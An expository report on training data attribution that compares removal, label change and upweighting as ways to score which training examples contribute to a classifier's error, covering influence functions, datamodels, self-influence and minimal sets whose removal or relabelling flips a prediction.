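# Removal, label change and upweighting: three ways to say which training data matter to a model error

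## What it means for a training example to be relevant to a model error

Training data attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by scoring the examples it was trained on. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to robust statistics, where researchers wanted to know how far a single outlying observation could pull a fitted regression line. People now use these methods to value data, trace memorised or copyrighted material and clean up faulty labels. Developers can also use them to investigate why a model got something wrong.

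A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) built a small classifier that sorts photographs of birds into ten species. They took ResNet18, an image network that had already learned general visual features from a large photograph collection, and trained it further on 300 labelled bird photographs. It classified 57% of 277 test photographs correctly, leaving about 120 errors to explain.

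For each photograph, the network produces ten probabilities, one per class, that add up to one, and it predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number, computed from these probabilities, that measures how badly the model did. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A training run passes over the training photographs several times (ten for the birds) and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

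Suppose a model classifies a test photograph of a sparrow. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to wren, 0.20 to sparrow, and the remaining 0.20 to the other eight species combined. The model therefore predicts wren, with a loss of 1.61, and the developer wants to investigate this error.

All 300 training photographs matter to the error in a loose sense, since each had some part in setting the model's parameters. Calling one more relevant than another is a claim about the model that different data would have produced, which nobody has trained yet. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked what would happen without a given training point, or if its values were slightly different. These two questions may have different answers. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an example's influence so that it has no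 value until one specifies the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the example, and the training process that leads from the intervention to a new model.

Researchers call such claims counterfactual in a fairly modest sense. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, uses the word for a comparison between models trained with and without some data, and disclaims the stricter meaning used in causal inference.

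### The leave-one-out score

The traditional way to finish the sentence is to leave the example out. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace this measure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. For a training example z and a test input t, the score is

score(z, t) = loss on t after retraining without z − loss on t before

where both models come from the same training procedure. If the sparrow photograph has a loss of 1.61 with the full training set and 1.40 after retraining without training photograph 17, then photograph 17 has a score of −0.21.

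A positive score means that removing the example makes the error worse, so the example helped the model towards the right answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such examples proponents. A negative score means that removing the example reduces the error, so the example contributed to it. These examples are called opponents. A developer looking for the cause of an error therefore starts with the examples that have the most negative scores.

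The order of subtraction is a convention, and it varies between papers. This report always subtracts before from after, whatever change the developer imagines making to the example. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) does the same, but gives its formula for the approximate score only "up to sign and dataset-size conventions". Nguyen and colleagues define the score exactly as above, but count a rise in loss as a negative effect when they rank examples for display.

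Computing all the leave-one-out scores takes one training run per example plus one for the full set, so the bird classifier needs 301 runs. That is feasible for 300 photographs but not for a model with millions of examples. Most research on attribution has gone into estimates that avoid retraining, above all influence functions, which are based on the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that one should distinguish the quantity being estimated from the method used to approximate it. Two methods may disagree because one estimates badly or because they estimate different quantities.

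The definition also assumes that training twice on the same data gives the same model. Neural networks usually differ between runs because the random starting values and the order of the data vary, so the score has to be an average over several runs.

### Three actions

Removal is one of three actions that Nguyen and colleagues offered developers as ways to define relevance. Removal means taking the example out of the training set and repeating the training run. The resulting change in the error is what the example contributed, given that all the other examples stayed in the set.

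Label change keeps the photograph and replaces its label, usually with the model's next most probable class. The retrained model still learns from the picture, but learns to associate it with a different bird.

Upweighting multiplies the example's loss by a factor above one, so that training puts more weight on getting this example right. Nguyen and colleagues used a factor of ten, which makes one photograph count about as much as ten copies of it would.

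Removal and upweighting both change how much an example counts in training. Removal reduces its weight to zero, and upweighting increases it by some factor. A label change keeps the weight the same but changes the label the model is trained to predict.

The subtraction is the same for all three actions, and with the loss as metric, a negative score always means that the action reduced the error. What the score implies about the example depends on the action. If removing a photograph lowers the loss, the photograph was contributing to the error. If upweighting it lowers the loss, it was probably already reducing the error but had too little weight to prevent it, so a negative upweighting score should not be read as the sign of a bad example. If changing its label lowers the loss, the old label was worse than the new one for this test input, but not necessarily wrong.

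### Three metrics

The metric is the quantity the developer compares before and after. Besides the loss, Nguyen and colleagues offered the probability of the true class (sparrow) and that of the predicted class (wren, the original model's choice). These metrics can give quite different impressions of the same change. Suppose that retraining without photograph 42 changes the results for the invented sparrow case as follows.

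| Metric | Before | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of wren (predicted class) | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Probability of sparrow (true class) | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Loss | 1.61 | 1.90 | +0.29 |

Removing photograph 42 makes the model much less sure of wren, its wrong prediction, but it also raises the loss because the probability of sparrow, the correct class, falls too. The photograph therefore contributed to the error as measured by the predicted class and reduced it as measured by the loss. Both readings are correct, because the other eight species gained the probability that wren and sparrow lost. This could not happen with only two classes, because the right class would gain whatever probability the wrong one lost.

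The meaning of a score's sign also depends on which label the loss uses. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines its score on the loss for the predicted label, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. Such an example is helpful when the prediction is right but supports the mistake when it is wrong. A positive leave-one-out score on the true label, by contrast, marks an example that opposes the mistake.

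The loss and the true-class probability are much more closely related, since one is a fixed function of the other. Li and colleagues prove that two metrics linked by a strictly increasing function rank all examples identically, provided the action and the training process stay fixed. The loss falls as the true-class probability rises, so the order is reversed, and a developer can use either metric within one training run without changing which examples rank as most relevant. Averaging over runs can make the rankings differ. Suppose removing photograph A leaves the sparrow probability at 0.50 in one run and 0.02 in another, for a mean probability of 0.26 and a mean loss of 2.30. If removing photograph B leaves it at 0.20 in both runs, the mean probability is 0.20 and the mean loss is 1.61. Removing A then looks better by probability but worse by loss, because the logarithm makes the loss very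 large in the run where the probability is 0.02.

The loss and the true-class probability also require the correct label for the test input. When that label is missing, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) suggests comparing the model's outputs directly. For a known error, the label is usually available.

The developer cares whether the model puts the bird in the right class, and none of the three metrics measures that directly. The sparrow probability could rise from 0.20 to 0.30, with a substantial drop in loss, and the model would still predict wren. The margin does track whether the prediction is right. It is the model's raw score for the true class minus its highest raw score for any other class, and the error disappears when it turns positive. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters on a simple classifier of clothing images. They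 applied one small training step on each of 1,000 candidate examples, measured the exact change at a test input, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by loss had a tau of 0.75 with the ranking by margin, but only 0.41 with the ranking by the raw score of a single class. Because the changes were measured exactly, the choice of metric alone accounts for the disagreement.

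### The action and the repair

A score measures the effect of an imagined change to the training data. The change the developer actually makes, which this text calls the repair, is a separate decision. For example, a developer may compute removal scores, find a wren labeled "sparrow" near the top of the list, and correct its label instead of deleting it. That is sensible, but the removal score did not measure the effect of the correction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this separation explicit for language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They use scores based on a small change of weight only to choose examples, then rewrite the responses in those examples.

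The repair someone makes to the training data may differ, for good reasons, from the action used to score the examples. One practitioner interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues preferred correcting data to removing them in fields such as medicine, where data are hard to obtain. Collecting new photographs, another common repair, has no exact counterpart among the actions, because one cannot score an example that does not exist. Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their tool because they could not predict what people would want to add, and used upweighting as a substitute.

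The choice of repair usually starts from a suspicion about the cause. The developers in the same study named a good many, and these recur:

- Wrong labels. Annotation is expensive and people make mistakes, even in well-known and carefully curated datasets, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note.
- Outdated data. Old records stay in the training set after the world has moved on, such as loan decisions made under a lending policy that the bank has since dropped.
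- Too few examples of a kind. The bird classifier had on average 30 training photographs per species, and if nearly all the sparrows sit in profile, a sparrow seen from the front is unfamiliar.
- A misleading feature. If most of the training wrens happen to perch on fences, the model may learn the fence.
- Overlapping classes. Two species may share most of their visible features, and the marks that separate them may not show in the photographs.

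Only the first two necessarily involve a fault in a particular example. An example can be relevant to an error without being faulty. For instance, a good, correctly labelled photograph of a wren on a fence can have a strongly negative leave-one-out score for a sparrow on a fence. Some suspected causes, such as stopping the training run too early, lie outside the data, and a list of scored examples is the wrong place to look for them.

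### Why similarity is not a fourth action

Several practitioners in the interviews wanted something simpler: the training examples that most resemble the test input. This is an established approach. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, an introductory page in the documentation of the software library quanda, lists it next to methods that estimate the effect of removal and retraining. It takes little compute, and a developer may well learn from the similar examples what kind of picture the model gets wrong.

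A similarity score compares two inputs without changing the training data, so it doesn't measure how such a change would affect the error. In its simplest form it also ignores the label. A photograph of a sparrow is equally similar to the test input whether it is labelled "sparrow" or "wren", though the two labels would push the model in opposite directions. Even with the label added, it isn't safe to assume that similar examples of the same class help and those of another class hurt. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten ones from sevens and found many sevens in the training set that made a test seven harder to recognise.

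Li and colleagues show that similarity can be expressed as a counterfactual. If the network's learned features are frozen and a single training step raises the model's output on the training example, whatever its label, the change in output at the test input is proportional to the similarity. The equivalence is exact, but the step was devised for the proof and doesn't correspond to anything a developer would do to a dataset. Similarity also ignores the training label, which matters in practice. When Li and colleagues gave a fifth of the examples in an image dataset wrong labels and used various methods to pick out the most suspect tenth, 22% of the examples picked by similarity were mislabelled, against 20% for random picks and 83% for the best method that used the training labels.

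## Removal: how the error changes when the example is left out

A training example can affect a model only by being in the training set, and removal measures that effect directly. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that even laypeople can understand the leave-one-out definition of influence and that it applies to any kind of model.

Removal also leaves the developer little to decide. To change a label they must choose a new one, and to upweight an example they must choose a factor, and a different choice may give a different score. Removal is also a repair that anyone with access to the training set can make, because they can delete a photograph without knowing about birds or deciding what the data should have been.

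Removal is hard to replace for some questions. In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training set to make the model misclassify a chosen input. The developer wants to know how the model would behave had it been trained without them. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe defences that search for abnormally influential examples, delete them and retrain. They also report that Black and Fredrikson (2021) proposed leave-one-out retraining as a test of fairness. If a bank's model refuses a loan but would have granted it had one other person's record been left out of a large training set, the decision looks arbitrary.

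### The influence function

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out score from a single trained model. Koh and Liang took it from robust statistics and applied it to modern classifiers in 2017.

Call the model's parameters θ, a list of p numbers, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the parameters have the values θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters that make the average loss R(θ) as small as possible. Call these θ̂. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one training example z. The new best parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise

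R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and setting ε = −1/n gives the model trained without z, because the extra term then cancels z's share of the average. The derivation gives the rate at which the parameters change with ε at ε = 0.

1. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient ∇ lists the slopes, one per parameter, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, a p-by-p table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂.
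3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
4. By the chain rule, the loss on the test input t changes at the rate −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

Removal corresponds to ε = −1/n, so multiplying the rate by −1/n gives the estimate

score(z, t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

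The two minus signs cancel, and the sign reads as it does for the leave-one-out score.

The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), shows how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. The test gradient, ∇L(t, θ̂), shows how sensitive the loss on the test input is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. If the parameters can move in some direction without much increase in the loss on those examples, removing z moves them further in that direction.

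Suppose a model with one parameter predicts a single number for the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared distance as its loss. The best value is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the parameter by −3/4, to 2.25. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 2. The estimated change is too small because the formula extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1/4. With 300 examples, the estimate would fall short of the true change by a third of a percent.

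### How accurate the estimate is

The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice, that it is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, meets these conditions when trained with a small penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test digit that the model got wrong, then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

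Neural networks break these assumptions. Their loss has many low points, training often stops before reaching one, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. In a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, they found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the trained parameters instead of starting afresh. This favours the influence function, which also starts from the trained model.

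According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Bae and colleagues (2022) later argued that influence functions in neural networks approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. A developer may still find this constrained version of removal useful, but its result may differ from that of deleting the example and training from scratch.

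Computing time was the other obstacle, because directly inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations, which is impractical when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion by estimating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once per error, then multiplying the result by each training gradient. Even so, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a single test input could take several hours.

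*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the methods have since been adapted to large language models. One widely used shortcut, K-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have two million in total. K-FAC assumes that the signals entering a layer are independent of the gradients coming back through it, which is not strictly true. Other methods reduce computation by basing scores on only the small set of parameters that fine-tuning adds, or by first filtering out training examples that seem unrelated to the test input.

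A second line of work addresses the accuracy problem by following the training run, rather than looking only at the finished model. These methods calculate how a small change in an example's weight at one step affects later steps, so they don't need a bowl-shaped loss or a finished run. They have errors of their own, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies where these come from and how to reduce them. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a library for running attribution methods on large language models.

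Better estimates may not make the scores more useful in practice. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark, tests attribution methods for language models on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all of these tasks, and simple baselines without attribution were sometimes good enough.

### Tracing an error to four patients

An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how removal scores can help a developer investigate an error. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

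They picked one of these errors at random and scored the training patients. The four children's scores were 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as the next patient's. The scores were strongly negative for the three children who had returned and strongly positive for the one who had not. The model's parameters were much less helpful, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

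The scores identified the right part of the data but not a bad record, because all four records were correct and the error came from the 20 that were missing. Deleting the records of the three children with negative scores would probably have fixed this particular error, but the model would then have had only one child to learn from.

### Self-influence and the spam experiment

A developer can also compute a training example's influence on itself by using its own gradient in place of the test gradient. This score, called self-influence, estimates how much the loss on the example would rise if the model were trained without it. Some researchers use it to measure how far a model has memorised an example.

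Self-influence is a common way to look for wrong labels. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains why it works. A model can still classify a normal example correctly when that example is left out of training, because it can learn the same thing from other examples. But if someone has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat", nothing else in the training set supports that label, so the loss on the photograph rises sharply when it is removed.

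Koh and Liang tested this in 2017 on a spam filter. They took 4,147 training emails, flipped the labels of a random 10% (about 415) and trained a logistic regression on word counts. They then ranked the emails by self-influence and simulated a person checking them from the top of the list and restoring every flipped label. For the same number of emails checked, this recovered more flipped labels than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss, and it raised test accuracy faster. The result held over 40 repetitions, each with a different set of flipped labels.

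Koh and Liang ranked emails by a removal score but measured accuracy only after correcting labels. The experiment therefore shows that removal scores can find label errors, but not whether deleting the same emails would have worked as well. The setting was also favourable because the labels were wrong at random, the simulated checker never made a mistake, and with only two classes the correct label for a mislabelled email was always the other one. The ranking did not use any test emails, so it could not connect a mislabelled email to a particular mistake by the filter.

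Self-influence does much worse when the problem is a misleading feature. Jung and colleagues studied image datasets in which most examples of a class share an irrelevant feature, such as a sea background for seagulls, and looked for the few examples that break the pattern. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the examples they picked by self-influence were right. A seagull over a desert still looks like a seagull, so the other seagulls help the model to classify it, and removing it raises the model's error on it only a little. They got better precision by using a loss that exaggerated the bias and computing the scores after only five passes over the data, when the model had learned little besides the background.

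### The smallest set whose removal changes the prediction

A lower loss may not correct the error, so one can instead look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change the predicted class. The size of this set helps explain the error. If deleting one photograph is enough, the prediction depends on that photograph, but if 80 must be deleted, the model has probably learned a broader pattern.

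Trying every set of ten photographs is impossible, because the bird classifier's 300 training photographs contain about 1.4 billion billion such sets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) avoided such a search when they tested whether dropping a small share of the data would overturn an empirical study's conclusion. They estimated each data point's influence on the result, then added up the largest effects until the total was big enough to change the conclusion. Refitting without those points shows whether the estimate was right.

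Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change an individual prediction. The search did not always return a set, but when it did, removing the set and retraining almost always changed the prediction. For many test inputs, removing tens of examples was enough. Predictions made with high confidence tended to need larger sets, but not always, so confidence alone does not show how few examples a prediction depends on. In one case, removing a single training example was enough, and that example resembled the test input only superficially. A ranking by influence could have put it first, but would not have shown that removing it alone would change the prediction.

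*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) proposes that people subject to an automated decision could use such a set to contest it, and makes the sets easier to find by changing the classifier. It keeps the features that a neural network has learned but uses a simpler method to make the prediction, such as a vote among the most similar training examples. One can then see which examples determined the prediction. The paper reports finding sets for more inputs than Yang and colleagues did, with more of the sets correct, and a classifier accuracy broadly comparable to the original network's. However, the sets explain the new classifier's predictions, and the original network might have decided differently.

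Changing a wrong prediction always corrects it if there are only two classes. But if a model that distinguishes ten bird species mistakes a sparrow for a wren, removing enough wrens from the training data may change the prediction to "robin". A developer who wants the sparrow classified correctly has to search for a set of training examples whose removal changes the prediction to "sparrow". The same kind of search works for changing labels instead of removing examples.

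### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues (2022) estimate the effect of removal by learning from many training runs. They train models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the test input, and fit a simple function that predicts the output from the list of examples included. They call this function a datamodel. In its linear form it is

predicted output = b + sum of the weights w of the included examples

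where b is a constant. Removing an example changes the predicted output by −w, and removing several changes it by minus the sum of their weights. Deng and colleagues class datamodels as simulators, since they stand in for the training process and can answer questions about subsets that nobody has trained on. ICML's *Data Attribution at Scale*, a conference tutorial, links such predictions to an older problem in statistics called weighted refitting, which classical methods struggle to solve for large models.

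A closely related method by Feldman and Zhang, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, trains many models on random subsets containing 70% of the data. An example's score is the average loss of the models trained without it minus the average loss of the models trained with it, so no function has to be fitted. For a set of 50,000 images, Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 training runs instead of the 50,001 that exact leave-one-out scores would need, and the same runs can be used for every test input. Neither method assumes anything about the shape of the loss, but both measure an average effect over smaller training sets, which can differ from the effect of removing the example from the full set.

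### Examples with near-duplicates

A well-known objection to leave-one-out scores is that they can miss the influence of redundant data. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a wren on a fence, and removing both would reduce the loss on the misclassified sparrow by 0.40. Removing only one might change nothing, because the model would still learn the same thing from the other. Each photograph would then score zero, even though together they account for much of the error.

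Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that in large models most predictions depend moderately on many training examples acting together, and that single examples matter greatly only for unusual inputs. They conclude that scoring examples one at a time is a poor way to understand most of what a model does.

The zero is correct for a developer who plans to delete just one of the photographs, since that deletion will have no effect. But it is misleading as an account of why the error occurs, and changing what one removes gives a better explanation. Scoring both photographs as a group gives −0.40. Averaging over smaller training sets also helps, since the duplicate is then sometimes missing. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, extends this by averaging the effect of removal over training sets of every size. If the two photographs are perfect substitutes and nothing else interferes, the scores are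 as follows.

| What is scored | Score |
|---|---|
| One photograph, leave-one-out | 0 |
| One photograph, averaged over random 70% subsets | −0.12 |
| One photograph, Shapley value | −0.20 |
| Both photographs, removed together | −0.40 |

The second score is −0.12 because the duplicate is missing from 30% of the subsets. The Shapley value splits the effect equally between the example and its duplicate.

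There are far too many possible groups to score them all, but a developer can start with groups that have something in common, such as photographs from one source or records from one hospital. Random subsets are little help with larger groups, because only about six in a million subsets containing 70% of the data would leave out all ten members of a group of ten. Adding up individual scores takes less computation, but the effect of removing a group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

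### Examples the model already fits well

The second objection is that the score favours training examples with large gradients. In Koh and Liang's formula for two-class logistic regression, one factor in the score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the training example's own label. This factor is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 0.60 if it is 40%. Other things being equal, the second example scores 60 times as high. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. In practice, a few odd or mislabelled examples can dominate the list for every test input, so the developer learns little about any particular error.

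An influence function can give a small score to a training example whose gradient is close to zero at the end of training. This score may well be accurate for a simple convex model, where an example that the model fits easily has little effect on the parameters, but it can be badly wrong for a neural network. Suppose a network has memorised an unusual photograph and gives its label a probability of 0.99, but would give it only 0.10 if it hadn't trained on the photograph. Removing the photograph would raise its loss from 0.01 to 2.30, but the influence function can miss this effect because the photograph's gradient is close to zero.

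One remedy is to use gradients from earlier in training, before the network had learned the photograph. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the training and test gradients at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the results. It attributes to each example a share of the changes in test loss during training, which is a different quantity from the leave-one-out score. HyDRA (Chen and colleagues, 2021) also uses earlier stages of training, but it estimates the effect of leaving the example out.

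The other remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Hammoudeh and Lowd, who developed this approach, find that it produces more meaningful rankings, but they stress that a gradient's length has a real effect on training. The resulting list may be more informative about a particular error, but because its scores ignore this effect, they no longer predict how much the loss would change if the developer deleted an example.

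## Label change: how the error changes when the example gets another label

Removing a photograph takes away both the picture and its label, so a removal score cannot show which of the two mattered. Changing only the label isolates its effect, which helps a developer who suspects annotation errors. If the original label is wrong and the new one is right, the label-change score also measures the effect of correcting the mistake.

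Correcting a wrong label keeps an example that deletion would throw away. Suppose a training set contains 30 photographs of sparrows, six of them mislabelled "wren". Deleting the six removes the false wrens but leaves the model only 24 sparrows to learn from, whereas correcting their labels gives it all 30. The difference matters most where new examples are expensive.

Some of the developers surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues also liked label change because, together with the class probabilities, it gave them a sense of the decision boundary, the line at which the model's prediction switches from one class to another. Relabelling a wren as a sparrow pushes the model towards "sparrow" for similar pictures. If relabelling one photograph moves the prediction for the misclassified sparrow a long way from wren towards sparrow, the boundary between the two species depends heavily on that photograph,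 at least near the misclassified bird. Removal is less specific, because the probability that wren loses may go to any other species.

### Choosing the new label

With ten species, each bird photograph has nine possible new labels and therefore nine label-change scores. Computing them all exactly would take 2,700 retraining runs instead of 300. Nguyen and colleagues used a rule that picks one new label per example:

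- If there are only two classes, flip the label.
- If there are more and the model misclassifies the training example, use the class it predicts.
- If there are more and the model classifies the training example correctly, use the second most probable class.

With more than two classes, the rule assumes that the model has learned the classes well. A good model may disagree with a label because another label describes the picture better, so the model's prediction is a sensible replacement. Nguyen and colleagues reason that when the model agrees with the label, one would want to change the label only if it was wrong, and the second most probable class is then the best guess.

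The bird classifier hardly meets this assumption. It misclassifies 43% of the test photographs, so its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Disagreement is somewhat stronger evidence on a training photograph, because training has pushed the model towards the given label and it still predicts something else. But the photograph may just be hard to classify, for example because a branch half hides the bird.

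When the model's prediction matches a photograph's existing label, there is even less reason to trust the new label, because the prediction is no evidence that the old one was wrong. If the old label is right, the score measures the effect of mislabelling the photograph. But if the old label is wrong and the network has memorised it, the second most probable class may be the true one.

With two classes, no such guess is needed because the new label is always the other class. In the survey's other scenario, a model recommended whether to approve a loan and was right for 68% of the test applicants. The model's accuracy does not affect which new label an applicant gets, though flipping a correct label still produces a wrong one. The rule was good enough for a survey about which information developers prefer, but a developer should not read its new labels as suggested corrections.

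Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, use an influence estimate to choose the class that would most lower the loss on a validation set, a separate set of correctly labelled examples. This assumes that the true class lowers this loss most. They tested the rule on two image datasets with faulty labels, CIFAR-10N (ten classes, in three versions with increasing noise) and CIFAR-100N (a hundred classes). The table shows how often the chosen label was the true one.

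| Influence estimate | CIFAR-10N, least noise | CIFAR-10N, medium | CIFAR-10N, most noise | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's | 5% | 9% | 19% | 0.3% |
| TracIn | 37% | 53% | 51% | 20% |
| Ye and colleagues' own | 95% | 92% | 86% | 71% |

With a poor estimate, the rule can do worse than picking one of the ten labels at random, which would be right 10% of the time. Much of the inaccuracy came from using a model that had finished training on the faulty labels. When Ye and colleagues applied Koh and Liang's estimate to the best checkpoint from earlier in training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10N rose to between 31% and 76%.

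Their own method first tunes the model on the clean validation images to find parameters where small changes barely raise the loss. It then scores how strongly each training example would disturb the tuned model, and this score is never negative. The label that disturbs the tuned model least is usually the one it already predicts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the tuning, and the method may be closer than it looks to using a better model's own prediction as the label.

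### Removal followed by addition

Changing an example's label gives the same training set as removing the example and adding it back with the new label. If removing photograph 17 lowers the loss on the misclassified sparrow by 0.21, and adding it back labelled as a sparrow lowers the loss by another 0.30, the label-change score is −0.51.

The influence function extends to this case. Write z for the example with its old label and z′ for the same picture with the new one. Instead of adding a small weight to one loss, move a small weight ε from the old loss to the new one, so that the parameters θ̂(ε) minimise

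R(θ) + ε [L(z′, θ) − L(z, θ)]

Setting ε = 1/n takes the old loss out of the average and puts the new one in its place.

1. At the minimum, ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε [∇L(z′, θ̂(ε)) − ∇L(z, θ̂(ε))] = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.
3. The parameters therefore change at the rate dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].
4. Multiplying by 1/n and by the test gradient gives the estimate.

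score(z → z′, t) ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

The part with ∇L(z, θ̂) is the removal estimate from the previous section. The part with ∇L(z′, θ̂) estimates the effect of adding the relabelled example.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) gives the change in parameters without the minus sign. The sign is needed, as the model that predicts a single number for the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows. If the 6 should have been a 2, the old gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the new one is 3 − 2 = 1, so the difference is 4. With the minus sign, the parameter changes by −4/4, from 3 to 2, which is the mean of the corrected data 1, 2, 3 and 2. Without it, the parameter would rise to 4. The omission is probably a misprint, since the predictions usually flipped as intended when Yang, Xu and Yu retrained their models.

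The label-change estimate is exact in this example because replacing one number with another leaves the curvature of the total loss unchanged. The removal estimate fell short because removing a number changes that curvature.

### Why well-fitted examples can score high

Removal scores are small for examples that the model already fits well. Label-change scores avoid this low-loss penalty because of the classifier's last layer.

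This layer gives each class k a raw score s_k. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The loss on a picture with label y, −log p_y, works out as

L(z) = −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

The gradient of an example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw scores is p_y − 1 for the labelled class y and p_k for every other class k, where p is the probability the model gives to a class. If the model gives "wren" a probability of 0.99 for a wren photograph labelled "wren", all these numbers are close to zero, and so is the estimated effect of removing the photograph.

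Now subtract this loss from the loss on the same picture with the new label y′. The logarithm is the same in both and cancels:

L(z′) − L(z) = s_y − s_y′

The gradient of this difference is 1 for the old class, −1 for the new class and 0 for the rest. It contains no probabilities, so it is the same whether the model gave the old label a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. The score still depends on the Hessian, the test gradient and the picture's features at the input to the last layer.

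With two classes, the removal gradient has the same direction as the label-change gradient but is only 1 − p times as long, where p is the probability the model gives the example's own label. This factor also causes the low-loss penalty. The label-change estimate equals the removal estimate divided by 1 − p, so it is 100 times as large when p = 0.99 and about 1.7 times as large when p = 0.40. With more than two classes, the ratio also depends on the new label.

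Exact retraining shows the same pattern. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and 99 of them repaid. A logistic regression with no penalty on its parameters gives such an applicant a 0.99 probability of repaying. Removing one applicant who repaid lowers this to 98/99, or 0.9899. Relabelling that applicant as a defaulter instead lowers it to 0.98, a change 99 times as large.

The same mechanism makes label change sensitive to near-duplicates, which leave-one-out scores can miss. Relabelling one of two nearly identical wren photographs gives the pair conflicting labels, so each photograph can get a high score. However, part of that score comes from the conflict, which was not in the original data. Unlike a removal score, which measures only what the example contributed to the model, a label-change score also includes what an invented example would contribute.

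### How many labels must change to flip a prediction

Yang, Xu and Yu looked for the smallest set of training examples whose relabelling would change a given prediction. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which meets the assumptions of the influence function, and five two-class datasets: loan applications, movie reviews, student essays, hate speech and tweets. For the texts, they gave the model either word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model.

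Their method uses the same search that Broderick, Giordano and Meager used for removals, but adds up the estimated effects of label flips until the total is large enough to move the predicted probability across the threshold between the classes. It takes only milliseconds per test input. If the total for the whole training set is still too small, it returns no set.

For three of the datasets, they compared the average size of these sets with those from two methods that remove examples instead.

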